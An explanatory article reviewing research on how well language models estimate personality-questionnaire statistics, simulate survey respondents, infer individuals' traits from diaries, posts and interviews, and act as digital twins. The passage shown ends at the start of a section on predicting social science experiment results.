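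Unlike GPT-4's DSM-5 items, the SAPA items were public, so GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus may have seen them in training. Schoenegger and colleagues couldn't find the individual correlations published anywhere, which makes it less likely that the models had memorized them. SurveyBot3000 performed about as well as PersonalityMap on the 249 pairs, but Hommel and Arslan had trained it on the same SAPA data, so this result is weak evidence of how it would do on new items.

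A proper human benchmark for the 2026 study would be cheap. The 254 lay people were paid $1.80 each, about $457 in total. For a similar sum, Monsa and colleagues could have people who hadn't answered either questionnaire make predictions for item pairs from both, and compare these with GPT-4's. GPT-4's 0.74 on the DSM-5 items would look ordinary if the crowd reached 0.85, but if the crowd reached only 0.60, GPT-4 would have outperformed a whole group of people, which neither language model did on this measure in 2024. The same people could also predict the item means, for which Schoenegger and colleagues offer no comparison.

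Even a clear win for GPT-4 would concern only the correlations between questionnaire items. The 2024 comparison was originally titled "Can AI Understand Human Personality?", and one reviewer complained that the researchers had reduced this question to a much narrower one. The published title mentions only correlations between personality items.

### Who made PersonalityMap

Some of the researchers had an interest in PersonalityMap's success. The company that developed it, Spark Wave, is listed among the authors' affiliations, and Spencer Greenberg, the second author, co-wrote the announcement of its launch. Greenberg and Over describe it in *PersonalityMap* as a free website with more than a million correlations from real studies, where visitors can also get predictions for pairs of statements that no study has covered. The service that recruited the lay people and the software that ran the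 survey are sister projects of PersonalityMap.

The announcement says that PersonalityMap outperformed all 254 non-experts and more than 99% of the 272 academic experts. This is accurate for individuals. PersonalityMap was closer to the truth than every lay person, and all but two of the experts, on more than half of the pairs that person had judged. But the announcement omits the comparison with the experts as a group, whose median predictions were about as good as PersonalityMap's. The paper's discussion section credits PersonalityMap with "outperforming even aggregate expert estimates", although the paper's own tests found no significant difference in either error or correlation.

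The researchers registered their main analyses in advance and made the data public, which reduces the risk that this interest affected the results. Others can use the data to check the calculations, but they can't inspect the network in the same way because it is proprietary.

Greenberg and Over also report that PersonalityMap predicted a correlation of 0.66 between an item about irritability and one about being anxious and easily upset, when the real correlation was 0.64. This example is weaker evidence than the 249 pairs because the real value is in the website's database and may have been in the training data. They acknowledge that predictions become less accurate for statements unlike those in the database. The test items were new to PersonalityMap, but they were conventional self-descriptions of the kind it had trained on, so it may not reach 0.91 on more unusual questions.

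### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of this comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so the study no longer shows whether a crowd of lay people can beat the best language models. Because the data for the 249 pairs are now public, a fair rerun would need new items and new human forecasters.

It could also test whether a model can identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong, which Schoenegger and colleagues left for future research. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) describes one way to do this, using the probabilities a language model calculates for each possible next piece of text. The method converts these probabilities into a range of likely values for the correlation between two variables, instead of a single number. If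 the ranges proved reliable, a psychologist could accept the narrow ones for a first draft of a questionnaire and check the rest with a small survey.

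## Asking a model to answer as many different people

In Monsa's study, GPT-4 stated the item means and item correlations directly. A researcher can also have a model fill in the questionnaire hundreds of times, each time in the role of a different person, and then calculate the same statistics from the answers. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls this approach emulation, and the invented participants are simulated respondents. Emulation is appealing because it produces a full table of answers, as a survey does, so a psychologist could calculate alpha or run a factor analysis on the table without asking the model for either.

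In an early attempt in 2024, de Winter and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people and answer several short questionnaires as each one. The answers to the ten-item BFI formed five clear components, as the Big Five theory predicts, and older characters scored lower on sensation seeking, as one would expect. But some other correlations differed from the published ones. The researchers then repeated this with four new sets of 2,000 people, including a realistic set and a set of film-like characters, and the correlations between traits changed from set to set. A psychologist who wanted to learn how two traits correlate in real people would therefore first have to know which set to use.

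### Italian students and their simulated counterparts

In September 2026, Carpi and De Vincenzo published a direct comparison of simulated respondents with real people. They already had the answers of 111 Italian university students, 87 of them women, to a ten-item Big Five questionnaire that GPT-4 had written. They then used GPT-4 Turbo to create two sets of 150 simulated respondents. For the first set, they gave the model the same general instruction every time, to answer as an Italian university student. For the second, they described a particular student in each request, choosing the age, gender, field of study, housing and employment at random.

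With the general instruction, the simulated answers bunched together and hardly varied on several items. The real students' answers to an item typically had a standard deviation above 1.2. Individual descriptions increased the spread, but it stayed below the human level. Both sets of simulated students also had overly favourable profiles, averaging higher than the real students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness. However, they scored lower on conscientiousness, which a bias towards favourable answers can't explain, though a stereotype of students might.

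Carpi and De Vincenzo also compared the ten correlations between pairs of the five traits in each group. Those from the general instruction correlated with the human ones at r = 0.37, and those from the individual descriptions at only 0.08. With the general instruction, most of the trait correlations were close to zero, apart from an exaggerated one between conscientiousness and agreeableness. With the individual descriptions, they were stronger but often wrong, and some had the wrong sign, especially those involving neuroticism.

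With only ten pairs, the correlations are very uncertain. Assuming the pairs are independent, a result of 0.37 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.8, and a result of 0.08 with one from about −0.6 to 0.7. The study therefore doesn't establish that individual descriptions made the match worse. A second group of 111 real students wouldn't have matched the first perfectly either, and Carpi and De Vincenzo don't report how close that match would be. The narrow spread of the answers is firmer evidence than the correlations. Carpi and De Vincenzo also point out that they tested one family of models on one short questionnaire, with students who were easy to recruit.

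### The Eysenck questionnaire

Simulated answers can also vary too much. Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, used a short version of the psychologist Hans Eysenck's questionnaire. It has 24 yes-or-no questions, six for each of four scales. Two scales measure extraversion and neuroticism. A third, psychoticism, covers impulsiveness and difficulty following rules. The fourth, the lie scale, is meant to detect people who present themselves too favourably, with questions such as "Do you always practice what you preach?"

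The researchers had GPT-4o write descriptions of 826 students at Spanish universities, with the same mix of ages and genders as a real sample from an earlier study. GPT-4o then answered the questionnaire as each of these students. The table shows the results for the Spanish version, whose scales run from 0 to 6.

| Scale | Real students: average (SD) | Simulated students: average (SD) | Alpha, simulated students |
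|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.56 (1.83) | 2.21 (2.67) | 0.97 |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 (1.85) | 3.28 (2.33) | 0.89 |
| Psychoticism | 1.71 (1.20) | 1.04 (1.05) | 0.58 |
| Lie scale (low = more flattering) | 3.29 (1.61) | 0.61 (0.60) | 0.13 |

The simulated students' extraversion scores were more spread out than the real students' scores. Their average was 2.21 with a standard deviation of 2.67, which is possible only if at least about three quarters of them scored exactly 0 or 6. GPT-4o had divided the students into complete introverts and complete extraverts, with few in between. This also explains the alpha of 0.97. With six items, that alpha implies an average item correlation of about 0.84, so a student who gave the extraverted answer to one question nearly always gave it to the other five.

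On the lie scale, almost all the simulated students gave almost all the flattering answers, and the same happened in English, Slovak, Portuguese, Hebrew and Turkish. The alpha of 0.13 is low because the answers varied so little. A psychologist testing the questionnaire on these answers might conclude that the lie scale was badly written, when the fault lay with the simulated respondents. Ferreira and colleagues find the low alpha for psychoticism encouraging, since that scale is often unreliable in real samples too. But the lie scale's result makes it risky to treat a low alpha as a sign that the simulation is realistic.

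GPT-4o did reproduce one difference between groups. Women scored higher than men on neuroticism in both samples, by 0.58 points among the real students and 0.85 among the simulated ones. Differences between fields of study were more extreme. The 80 simulated students of art and design averaged 5.86 out of 6 on neuroticism, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so nearly all had the highest possible score. Earlier research has also found higher neuroticism among real arts students, but a real group's scores would almost certainly vary more.

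Raising the temperature, which makes the model's output more random, doesn't reliably make its scores vary as much as people's. Ferreira and colleagues also ran GPT-4 Turbo 100 times at each of four temperatures, without describing a person. At the highest temperature, its scores for extraversion and neuroticism varied about as much as those of the real students. But the standard deviation was only 0.50 for its psychoticism scores, less than half the students' figure, and 0.45 for its lie scores, less than a third of the students' figure.

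### Stating a correlation and reproducing it

Carpi and De Vincenzo propose an explanation for the mismatched correlations, though their study didn't test it. A real person's answers all come from the same individual, so someone who worries a lot will probably also say they are easily upset. They argue that a language model generates each answer from learned associations between words and from cues in the prompt, "without an enduring individual history that constrains answers across traits".

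An invented example shows how following cues could reverse a correlation. Suppose that among both men and women, more neurotic students tend to be less agreeable. A model that has learned that women score slightly higher than men on both traits might give every male student 2.5 for neuroticism and 3.5 for agreeableness, and every female student 3.0 and 4.0. All four averages may be right, but the two traits would correlate at exactly +1 across the simulated students, because those students differ only in gender.

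Short descriptions also leave out most of the reasons why people answer differently. Suppose that age, gender and similar details account for 5% of the variation in the answers to an item, and that the human standard deviation is 1.2. If a model gives the correct average answer for each description, the standard deviation across simulated respondents is only

1.2 × √0.05 = 0.27

The model could restore the spread by adding random differences, but if it changed each answer independently, the correlations between items would stay close to zero. To raise them, it would have to give a particular student more anxious answers on all the relevant items.

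Stating a correlation is easier than reproducing it through role-play. To say that two items correlate at 0.4, a model only needs to know roughly how strongly they are related. In role-play, it has to fill out hundreds of separate questionnaires that together produce that correlation, normally without seeing the others as it fills out each one.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives direct evidence of such a gap for single public-opinion questions. When asked a question repeatedly as the same invented person, the models gave the same answer every time on more than half of the questions. But a model could describe fairly accurately how answers were distributed in the population. Asking for this description in a single request produced less than half the error of adding up the answers of simulated respondents.

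Jang and colleagues link the problem to instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. In every model family they could compare, the version before this training was better at producing varied answers. This is plausible, since an assistant usually has to give the best answer, while a simulated population should also include a realistic share of less likely answers.

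*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) had already identified this gap, which it called the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". It recommended having the model state the distribution and using a separate program to draw answers from it. A program could do the same for a whole questionnaire, using the model's predicted correlations between items, as long as those correlations were compatible. (If items A and B correlate at 0.9, and B and C do too, A and C must correlate at 0.62 or higher.) But the answers would contain no information beyond the model's estimates.

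None of these studies compares the two methods on the item correlations of one personality questionnaire. Monsa's results are for item correlations, while Carpi and De Vincenzo's are for trait correlations and come from a different questionnaire and a different version of the model. A fair test would have one model do both tasks with the same items and compare both results with the same people's answers.

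### What newer models do better

Such a test might be possible sooner than the Italian results suggest, because some newer models reproduce patterns of correlation fairly well in role-play. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models play 100 real employees from a Lithuanian sample of 263 and answer 68 items about work and organisational change. The models were given eleven details about each employee, including age, job level and how much change the person's workplace had recently gone through.

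The best model's item correlations matched those of the full human sample at 0.81. When the researchers compared 53 of the real employees with the other 210, the match was only 0.76, partly because a group of 53 gives imprecise correlations. The 0.81 is also higher than GPT-4's results, but the 68 items came from four questionnaires on different subjects, so a model could get much of the pattern right just by recognising which items belong together.

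The individual simulated respondents were still unrealistic. A simulated employee's answers typically varied less than a real employee's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 against 1.19. For the typical model, a program trained to tell simulated respondents from real ones could identify the simulated one in a pair about 99% of the time. Scales that are supposed to measure different things were also harder to tell apart in the simulated answers. On average, 67% of the pairs of scales failed a standard check for being distinct, compared with 33% in the human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize that a model may form a general impression from the description, such as "hardworking", and apply it to every scale.

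The models reproduced some differences between groups well. Switching the person described between manager and non-manager moved the scores by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46 between managers and other employees.

A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), extended the comparison to 47 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It scored each release in ten product lines on an overall index of similarity to the human data. The newest release was not clearly better than the earlier ones in any line, and in five lines it was clearly worse than one of them. However, the index is imprecise. A second group of 100 real employees scored lower on it than the best models did.

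The follow-up also included 14 models of a new type, which return a probability for each point on the rating scale instead of writing answers. These models treat every item separately. Of the 47 ordinary models, 33 reproduced the pattern of item correlations better than all 14 did. This fits Carpi and De Vincenzo's explanation, because an ordinary model that writes all 68 answers in one text can keep the later ones consistent with the earlier ones. But the two types also received their instructions in different forms, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

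Better models may not help much if the descriptions contain too little information. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a simple statistical model to other employees' answers and the same eleven details. It predicted a person's answers only 1.0% better than a forecast based only on how often other people had chosen each answer.

### Bias in invented people

Researchers without real people to describe can use a model to generate them, but then the model also determines who is in the sample. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Personality Trap*, using the English answers of the 826 simulated students from the Eysenck study. They gave each student's answers, without the original age or gender, to five models and asked each model to describe the person, specifying eight attributes that included gender, race, religion and political orientation.

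| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 45% | 29% | 99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88% | 9% | 3% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 78% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

All five models worked from the same students' answers, so the large differences between models in the gender of the people they invented reflect the models' own assumptions. Of the students, 79% were women. The invented people averaged about 30 years old, roughly ten years older than the students, and most lived in large American cities. None of the models invented a Muslim or Jewish person. A psychologist testing a questionnaire on such a sample could easily miss an item that people from an absent group understand differently.

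Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give every person the highest possible psychoticism score and left the other scales unchanged. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o, and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no evidence that links high psychoticism to gender identity or sexual orientation. The scale is associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour, so they warn that the models may be reproducing a harmful stereotype. With Llama 3.1 70B, the male share rose instead, from 78% to 94%.

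GPT-4o, not real students, gave the starting answers, so the results are limited evidence of how models would describe real people. The simulated students were unusually introverted and had nearly perfect lie scores, which may explain some of the skew in the descriptions.

The models then answered the Eysenck questionnaire as each invented person. For extraversion, alpha was 1.00 after rounding with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a control, the researchers created 826 sets of random answers with the same share of yes answers to each question. The average scores stayed almost the same, but alpha fell to about zero. Amidei and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that the models portray coherent personalities. But some descriptions closely paraphrased the questionnaire, such as one of a person who "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", so a model can answer the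 matching question by copying. Real people are also less consistent, since someone can love parties and still prefer to stay in the background.

### Interviews instead of short descriptions

Longer descriptions should help if short ones contain too little information. For *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (2025), Wang, Zou and colleagues collected interviews from 357 real people. Personality psychologists had chosen the 32 questions, on subjects such as childhood, work, friendships and fears, to bring out traits without repeating questionnaire items. Seven models then answered the BFI-2, a newer, 60-item version of the BFI, using each transcript as the description of one simulated respondent.

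For comparison, the same models answered as 300 people, each described in five short sentences such as "I have black spiky hair." The human benchmark was a separate group of 1,559 people. The table shows the standard deviations of the trait scores for GPT-4o.

| Trait | Real people | Short descriptions | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Agreeableness | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
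| Conscientiousness | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Openness | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| **Average** | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Short descriptions produced 64% of the human spread and interviews 82%, so the interviews closed about half of the gap. The spread improved most for neuroticism and hardly at all for conscientiousness. The gain was smaller for single items, where the average difference from the human standard deviation fell from 0.44 to 0.34. Interviews brought six of the seven models closer to the human spread of trait scores, but Llama 3 70B's average difference rose from 0.06 to 0.20.

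The remaining gap may partly reflect a real difference between the interviewees and the benchmark group, who were different people. When Wang and colleagues tried out the interview on university participants, the participants' own trait scores had an average standard deviation of only 0.66. If the 357 interviewees varied as little, GPT-4o's 0.67 would be about right.

Interviews improved the averages less. GPT-4o's trait averages were off by 0.42 points with short descriptions and 0.38 with interviews. Its simulated interviewees had an average openness of 3.14, while the real benchmark group had 3.97.

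Simulated answers can also vary widely without resembling human ones. Wang and colleagues tried a third kind of description, which used adjectives such as "extremely friendly, extremely energetic". With GPT-4o, the answers had an average standard deviation of 1.01, well above the human figure. But the simulated people clustered at the extremes, and their answers fitted the expected Big Five structure worse than those from the interviews.

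The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average, or about 200 hours for all 357 people. Those people could have answered a new questionnaire in a fraction of that time, so the method saves no time if a psychologist has only one questionnaire to test. It could save time if researchers reuse the same transcripts for many questionnaires, provided that the interviews contain information about the traits those questionnaires measure.

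## Predicting one person's answers

GPT-4's estimates in the 2026 study were for the whole group, but some headlines suggested it could predict a particular person's answers. That is much harder, and a model can attempt it only with information about that person. Researchers have tried using diaries, Facebook posts, long interviews and answers to other questionnaires.

### Answers to other questions

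In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave several language models the answers of 816 people in China to a 20-item Big Five questionnaire. The models then role-played each person in turn and filled in nine other questionnaires, on subjects such as stress, anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. The 816 people had also answered these nine questionnaires.

For their main measure, the researchers calculated how strongly each Big Five trait correlated with each of the other scales in the human answers and in the models' answers, then plotted one set of correlations against the other. A straight line accounted for 92% of the variation for Gemini 2.5, compared with 52% for a simpler program that used only similarity of wording. The slope of Gemini's line was 1.42, so two scores that correlated at 0.30 in real people typically correlated at about 0.43 in Gemini's answers.

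When Liu and colleagues compared each person's predicted score on a scale with the real one, the average correlation over people ranged from 0.37 for Gemini to 0.44 for Claude. Yet they conclude in the abstract that language models can "precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits".

An invented example shows how the pattern can match so well when the individual predictions are modest. Suppose that neuroticism and extraversion are unrelated to each other, and that a forecaster knows only these two traits and makes the best possible predictions from them:

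| Correlation | Real scores | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worry with neuroticism | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Worry with extraversion | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Asking for help with neuroticism | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Asking for help with extraversion | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The predicted correlations are exactly twice the real ones, so a straight line fits them perfectly. But for both worry and asking for help, the predictions correlate with people's real scores at only 0.5. How much someone worries also depends on their health, their job and many other things that the two traits don't capture. These influences weaken the correlations among real people but are missing from the predictions.

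Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the correlations are exaggerated because the models filter out the noise in human answers and behave like idealised participants. Carelessness can explain only a little of the exaggeration, since the correlations among the Big Five were 1.08 times as strong in the 309 people who passed the attention checks as in the whole sample. An ordinary linear regression also exaggerated the correlations, and its slopes fell from 1.55 to 1.12 as the researchers added random noise to its predictions. The exaggeration is therefore poor evidence of psychological reasoning. The comparison with similarity of wording is better evidence that the models had learned something about how traits go together.

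### Diaries and streams of thought

A person's own words may contain information that a rating scale leaves out. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people on the Big Five from their own words. One group of participants had recorded whatever was on their minds, and another had kept short video diaries. The models' scores agreed with the participants' self-ratings about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. The average of the seven models' scores agreed best.

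The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* says the study included more than 160 people and suggests that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends do. The release acknowledges that the researchers did not test the models against judgments from friends or family, but used benchmarks from earlier research. They also treated each participant's self-rating as the correct answer, which puts friends at a disadvantage. If someone is less patient than they believe, a friend who has noticed this will disagree with the self-rating and appear less accurate.

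The best figures come from a follow-up with the people who kept video diaries. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) studied psychological problems instead of the Big Five. For about two weeks, 108 people spent a minute a day describing the most significant event of their day. Six models rated the transcripts for five kinds of problem, including negative emotion, detachment from others and antagonism. The models' pooled ratings, based on about 15 minutes of speech per person, correlated with the participants' own daily ratings at 0.42 on average. This is close to the agreement of 0.43 to 0.45 that earlier research found between people's self-ratings and other people's ratings of such problems.

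However, the diaries and the self-ratings covered the same days, so a bad fortnight would affect both. The participants had filled in a questionnaire about lasting traits at the start of the study, and the models' ratings correlated with it at only 0.28 on average. That figure is more relevant to personality, which should last longer than a fortnight.

The models' ratings of antagonism were unrelated to trained interviewers' ratings of the same people. The participants' own daily ratings did no better. Ringwald and colleagues suggest that people don't bring up their hostile or impulsive behaviour when they talk about their day, though they will admit to it if asked. The same could apply to an item such as "often suspects others' motives", since a suspicious person might keep a diary for two weeks without mentioning their suspicions.

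### Facebook posts and short interviews

In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025), Marengo, Montag and Settanni used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro to score 1,214 Italians on the Big Five from two years of Facebook posts. The two models' scores agreed well, with correlations from 0.58 for neuroticism to 0.83 for extraversion, but their combined scores correlated with people's self-ratings at only 0.18 to 0.31. Models can therefore agree without being accurate, because both may make the same error when scoring, for example, a cheerful post.

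Even the correlations of 0.18 to 0.31 somewhat overstate how well GPT-4's predictions matched people's self-ratings. The self-ratings came from a questionnaire with only two items per trait, and Marengo and colleagues adjusted the correlations for its unreliability. They divided each correlation by the square root of alpha to estimate what it would be with a perfectly reliable questionnaire. For extraversion, alpha was 0.70, so the reported 0.27 was about 0.23 before the adjustment. For agreeableness, alpha was only 0.32, so the reported 0.24 was about 0.14.

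In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported even weaker results from interviews. Their 518 participants had spent up to three minutes answering each of three to five questions about their previous day and about experiences such as an injury or a frightening event. GPT-5 mini read the transcripts and estimated each person's Big Five scores. The correlations with self-ratings ranged from −0.09 for extraversion to 0.16 for conscientiousness. For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the average error was more than 1.4 points on a scale from 1 to 5. That is larger than the standard deviation of either trait, so giving everyone the group average would have been more accurate.

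It is not clear why GPT-5 mini did so much worse than the models that read diaries. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people reveal more when they can talk about anything they like. The methods also differed. Wright's team had several models answer personality questions as each person would and averaged the results, while GPT-5 mini gave trait scores directly.

The interviews did contain usable information. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini further on the transcripts and scores of 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, it reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but its result for openness stayed slightly below zero. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in a large sample of written answers, where models without such training performed worst.

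The correlation of 0.72 may partly reflect which group a person came from. The participants were firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people who had been through an injury or trauma, first-year students and other local adults, and each group had answered different questions. If firefighters rated themselves as much more conscientious than students, a model could do well by recognising a firefighter's interview. A simpler program in the same study reached 0.58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people, and did no better with 414. Possibly it had learned to tell the groups apart, which is an easy task, although the researchers think the program's fixed settings may be responsible. Calculating the correlation within each group would help show how much the differences between groups contributed.

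A model can also ask its own questions. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a model held a conversation with each participant, and its scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at 0.38 to 0.58. Participants rated both sets of scores equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, even for extraversion and agreeableness, where the two methods gave significantly different results. People's own ratings are therefore a weak test of a profile's accuracy.

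### A two-hour interview

The best-known attempt to simulate particular people used much longer interviews. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of opinions and circumstances, and the 44-item BFI. A language model predicted each person's answers from their interview transcript.

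People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers had everyone answer again two weeks later. The first version of the study, in 2024, reported an accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, meaning that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, it doesn't mean that 85% of the predictions were right.

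Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The third column of the table shows each accuracy divided by 79.5%, the accuracy that people achieved themselves.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct survey answers | Relative to people's own consistency | Average error in Big Five scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, or average score | 59.3% | 75% | 0.65 |
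| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 0.65 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 0.57 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 87% | 0.49 |
| Interview and other answers | 72.8% | 92% | 0.47 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 0.30 |

Guessing the most common answer therefore gives a relative accuracy of 75% without any information about the person. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between that guess's accuracy, 59.3%, and 79.5% each method closes. Demographic details close 5% of the gap, the interview 50%, and the interview and other answers together 67%.

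A forecaster can in principle predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, although researchers often treat that consistency as a ceiling. Suppose someone is undecided about a question and would answer yes on four days out of five. The chance that two of their answers match is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, but a forecaster who always predicts yes would be right 80% of the time. Consistency can also overstate the ceiling, because people who remember what they answered two weeks earlier will look more consistent than they are.

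To limit how much the model's input gave away the answers, the researchers removed survey questions that largely repeated the interview. When the model predicted a Big Five item, they also withheld the person's answers to other items on the same trait. The interviews still directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and the model could have inferred the answers to about another four in ten from them. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

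With only a random fifth of each interview transcript, the language model's accuracy was still 67.1%, which kept about three quarters of the interview's advantage over demographic details. A conventional statistical program that used demographic details and other survey answers reached 72.6%, and the language model was no more accurate than that. But the program had to be trained on other people's answers to the question it was predicting. A psychologist with a new questionnaire has no such answers, so the language model would be more useful there.

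The Big Five results also include correlations, which look better than the errors in the table. They rise from 0.73 with demographic details to 0.86 with the interview and other answers. As Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, point out, Park's team calculates its correlations within each person, over questions, and not over people. Most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, so a generic profile already resembles almost everyone's. Here is an invented person beside an invented average profile:

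| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profile | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| This person | 3.2 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The two rows correlate at 0.73, although the average profile contains no information about this person. This explains how predictions from demographic details in the real study could also reach a correlation of 0.73, even though their average error was no smaller than that of guessing the average for everyone.

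### Digital twins on new questions

A language model with detailed information about a real person is often called a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public data set for building such twins, and it contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. In a first test, the twins' accuracy was 72%, which is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. But the researchers didn't test how well a model would do with demographic details alone.

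Peng and colleagues made that comparison in a much larger test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a person would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They gave each twin its person's answers to the original questions, including 279 about personality. They calculated accuracy by dividing the error by the range of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

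| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Average correlation over people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers did not bring the twins' answers significantly closer to the real ones than demographic details already had. They did improve the correlation, so the twins were somewhat better at predicting which of two people would give the higher answer.

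A correlation of 0.20 is low, even allowing for inconsistent human answers. If people's answers to a question correlate at only 0.5 with their answers two weeks later, the highest correlation a forecaster can expect is √0.5, or 0.71. The twins also differed from each other less than the real people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

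Park's team checked for this last problem and found the opposite. Their simulations, given the interview and other survey answers, matched the real person 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a model given no personal information. Park's team used a newer model, which may explain the different result, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their variations raised the average correlation above 0.23.

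The choice of questions is a more likely explanation. The General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people discuss at length in a two-hour interview about their lives. Whether someone would share a particular article is much harder to work out from a personality questionnaire. Park's results support this explanation. The same model also predicted how the same participants played economic games for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. The interview and survey answers did not improve these predictions. The average error with them was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for demographic details and 0.28 for guessing the average.

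New personality items are probably among the easier ones to predict, because they resemble the information a twin already has. The twins' correlations were higher for outcomes related to personality and lower where people might want to make a good impression. That could be a problem for items based on descriptions of personality disorders.

### How much a correlation of 0.4 reveals about one person

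Several of these methods reach a correlation of about 0.4 with people's own scores. To see what that means for an individual, take the extraversion scores of Zhu's participants, which had an average of 3.03 and a standard deviation of 1.09. If a prediction correlates with the real scores at r, the real scores spread around the prediction with a standard deviation of

1.09 × √(1 − r²)

With r = 0.4, the standard deviation of the prediction errors is 1.00, only 8% less than the original spread of 1.09. If the model rates someone one standard deviation above average, the best forecast of that person's score is 3.03 + 0.4 × 1.09, or 3.47. If the scores follow a bell curve, 95% of people with this forecast will score within 1.96 points of it, between 1.5 and the top of the scale, which rules out little more than extreme introversion.

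The next table shows the same calculation for other correlations. The last column gives the chance of correctly picking the more extraverted of two random people.

| Correlation over people | Example | 95% range around the forecast | Correct order for two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The same estimate for everyone | ±2.14 | 50% |
| 0.2 | Digital twins on new questions | ±2.09 | 56% |
| 0.4 | Twenty Big Five answers, or two weeks of diaries | ±1.96 | 63% |
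| 0.7 | Conscientiousness from interviews, after extra training | ±1.53 | 75% |

These ranges apply only if someone has first corrected the model's estimates using real scores. Without that correction, errors can be much larger, as they were for GPT-5 mini.

Park's correlations don't belong in this table because they aren't calculated across people, but the average errors can be roughly converted into correlations that are. Adding the interview and other answers reduced the error from 0.65 to 0.47, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The interview alone reduced it to 0.57, which corresponds to a correlation slightly below 0.5.

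A correlation of 0.4 is more useful for choosing among many people than for describing one. Suppose a clinic has predictions for 1,000 people and wants to find the 100 with the highest neuroticism. If it invites the 100 with the highest predictions, about 27 of them will be in the true top 100, compared with 10 if it chose at random. But it would also invite about 73 people who aren't in the top 100 and miss the same number who are.

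## Predicting the results of social science experiments

Most social scientists want to know whether a message or a policy changes people's answers on average, not what a particular person will answer. To find out, they randomly assign people to groups, or conditions, show the message to one group and ask everyone the same question. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect. In Monsa's study, GPT-4 estimated the average answers of a single group. A treatment effect depends on the averages of two groups, which often differ only slightly.

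In July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer reported in Nature that GPT-4 could predict many of these effects. They had collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had all preregistered their experiments, recording their plans in advance.

### From simulated answers to an effect

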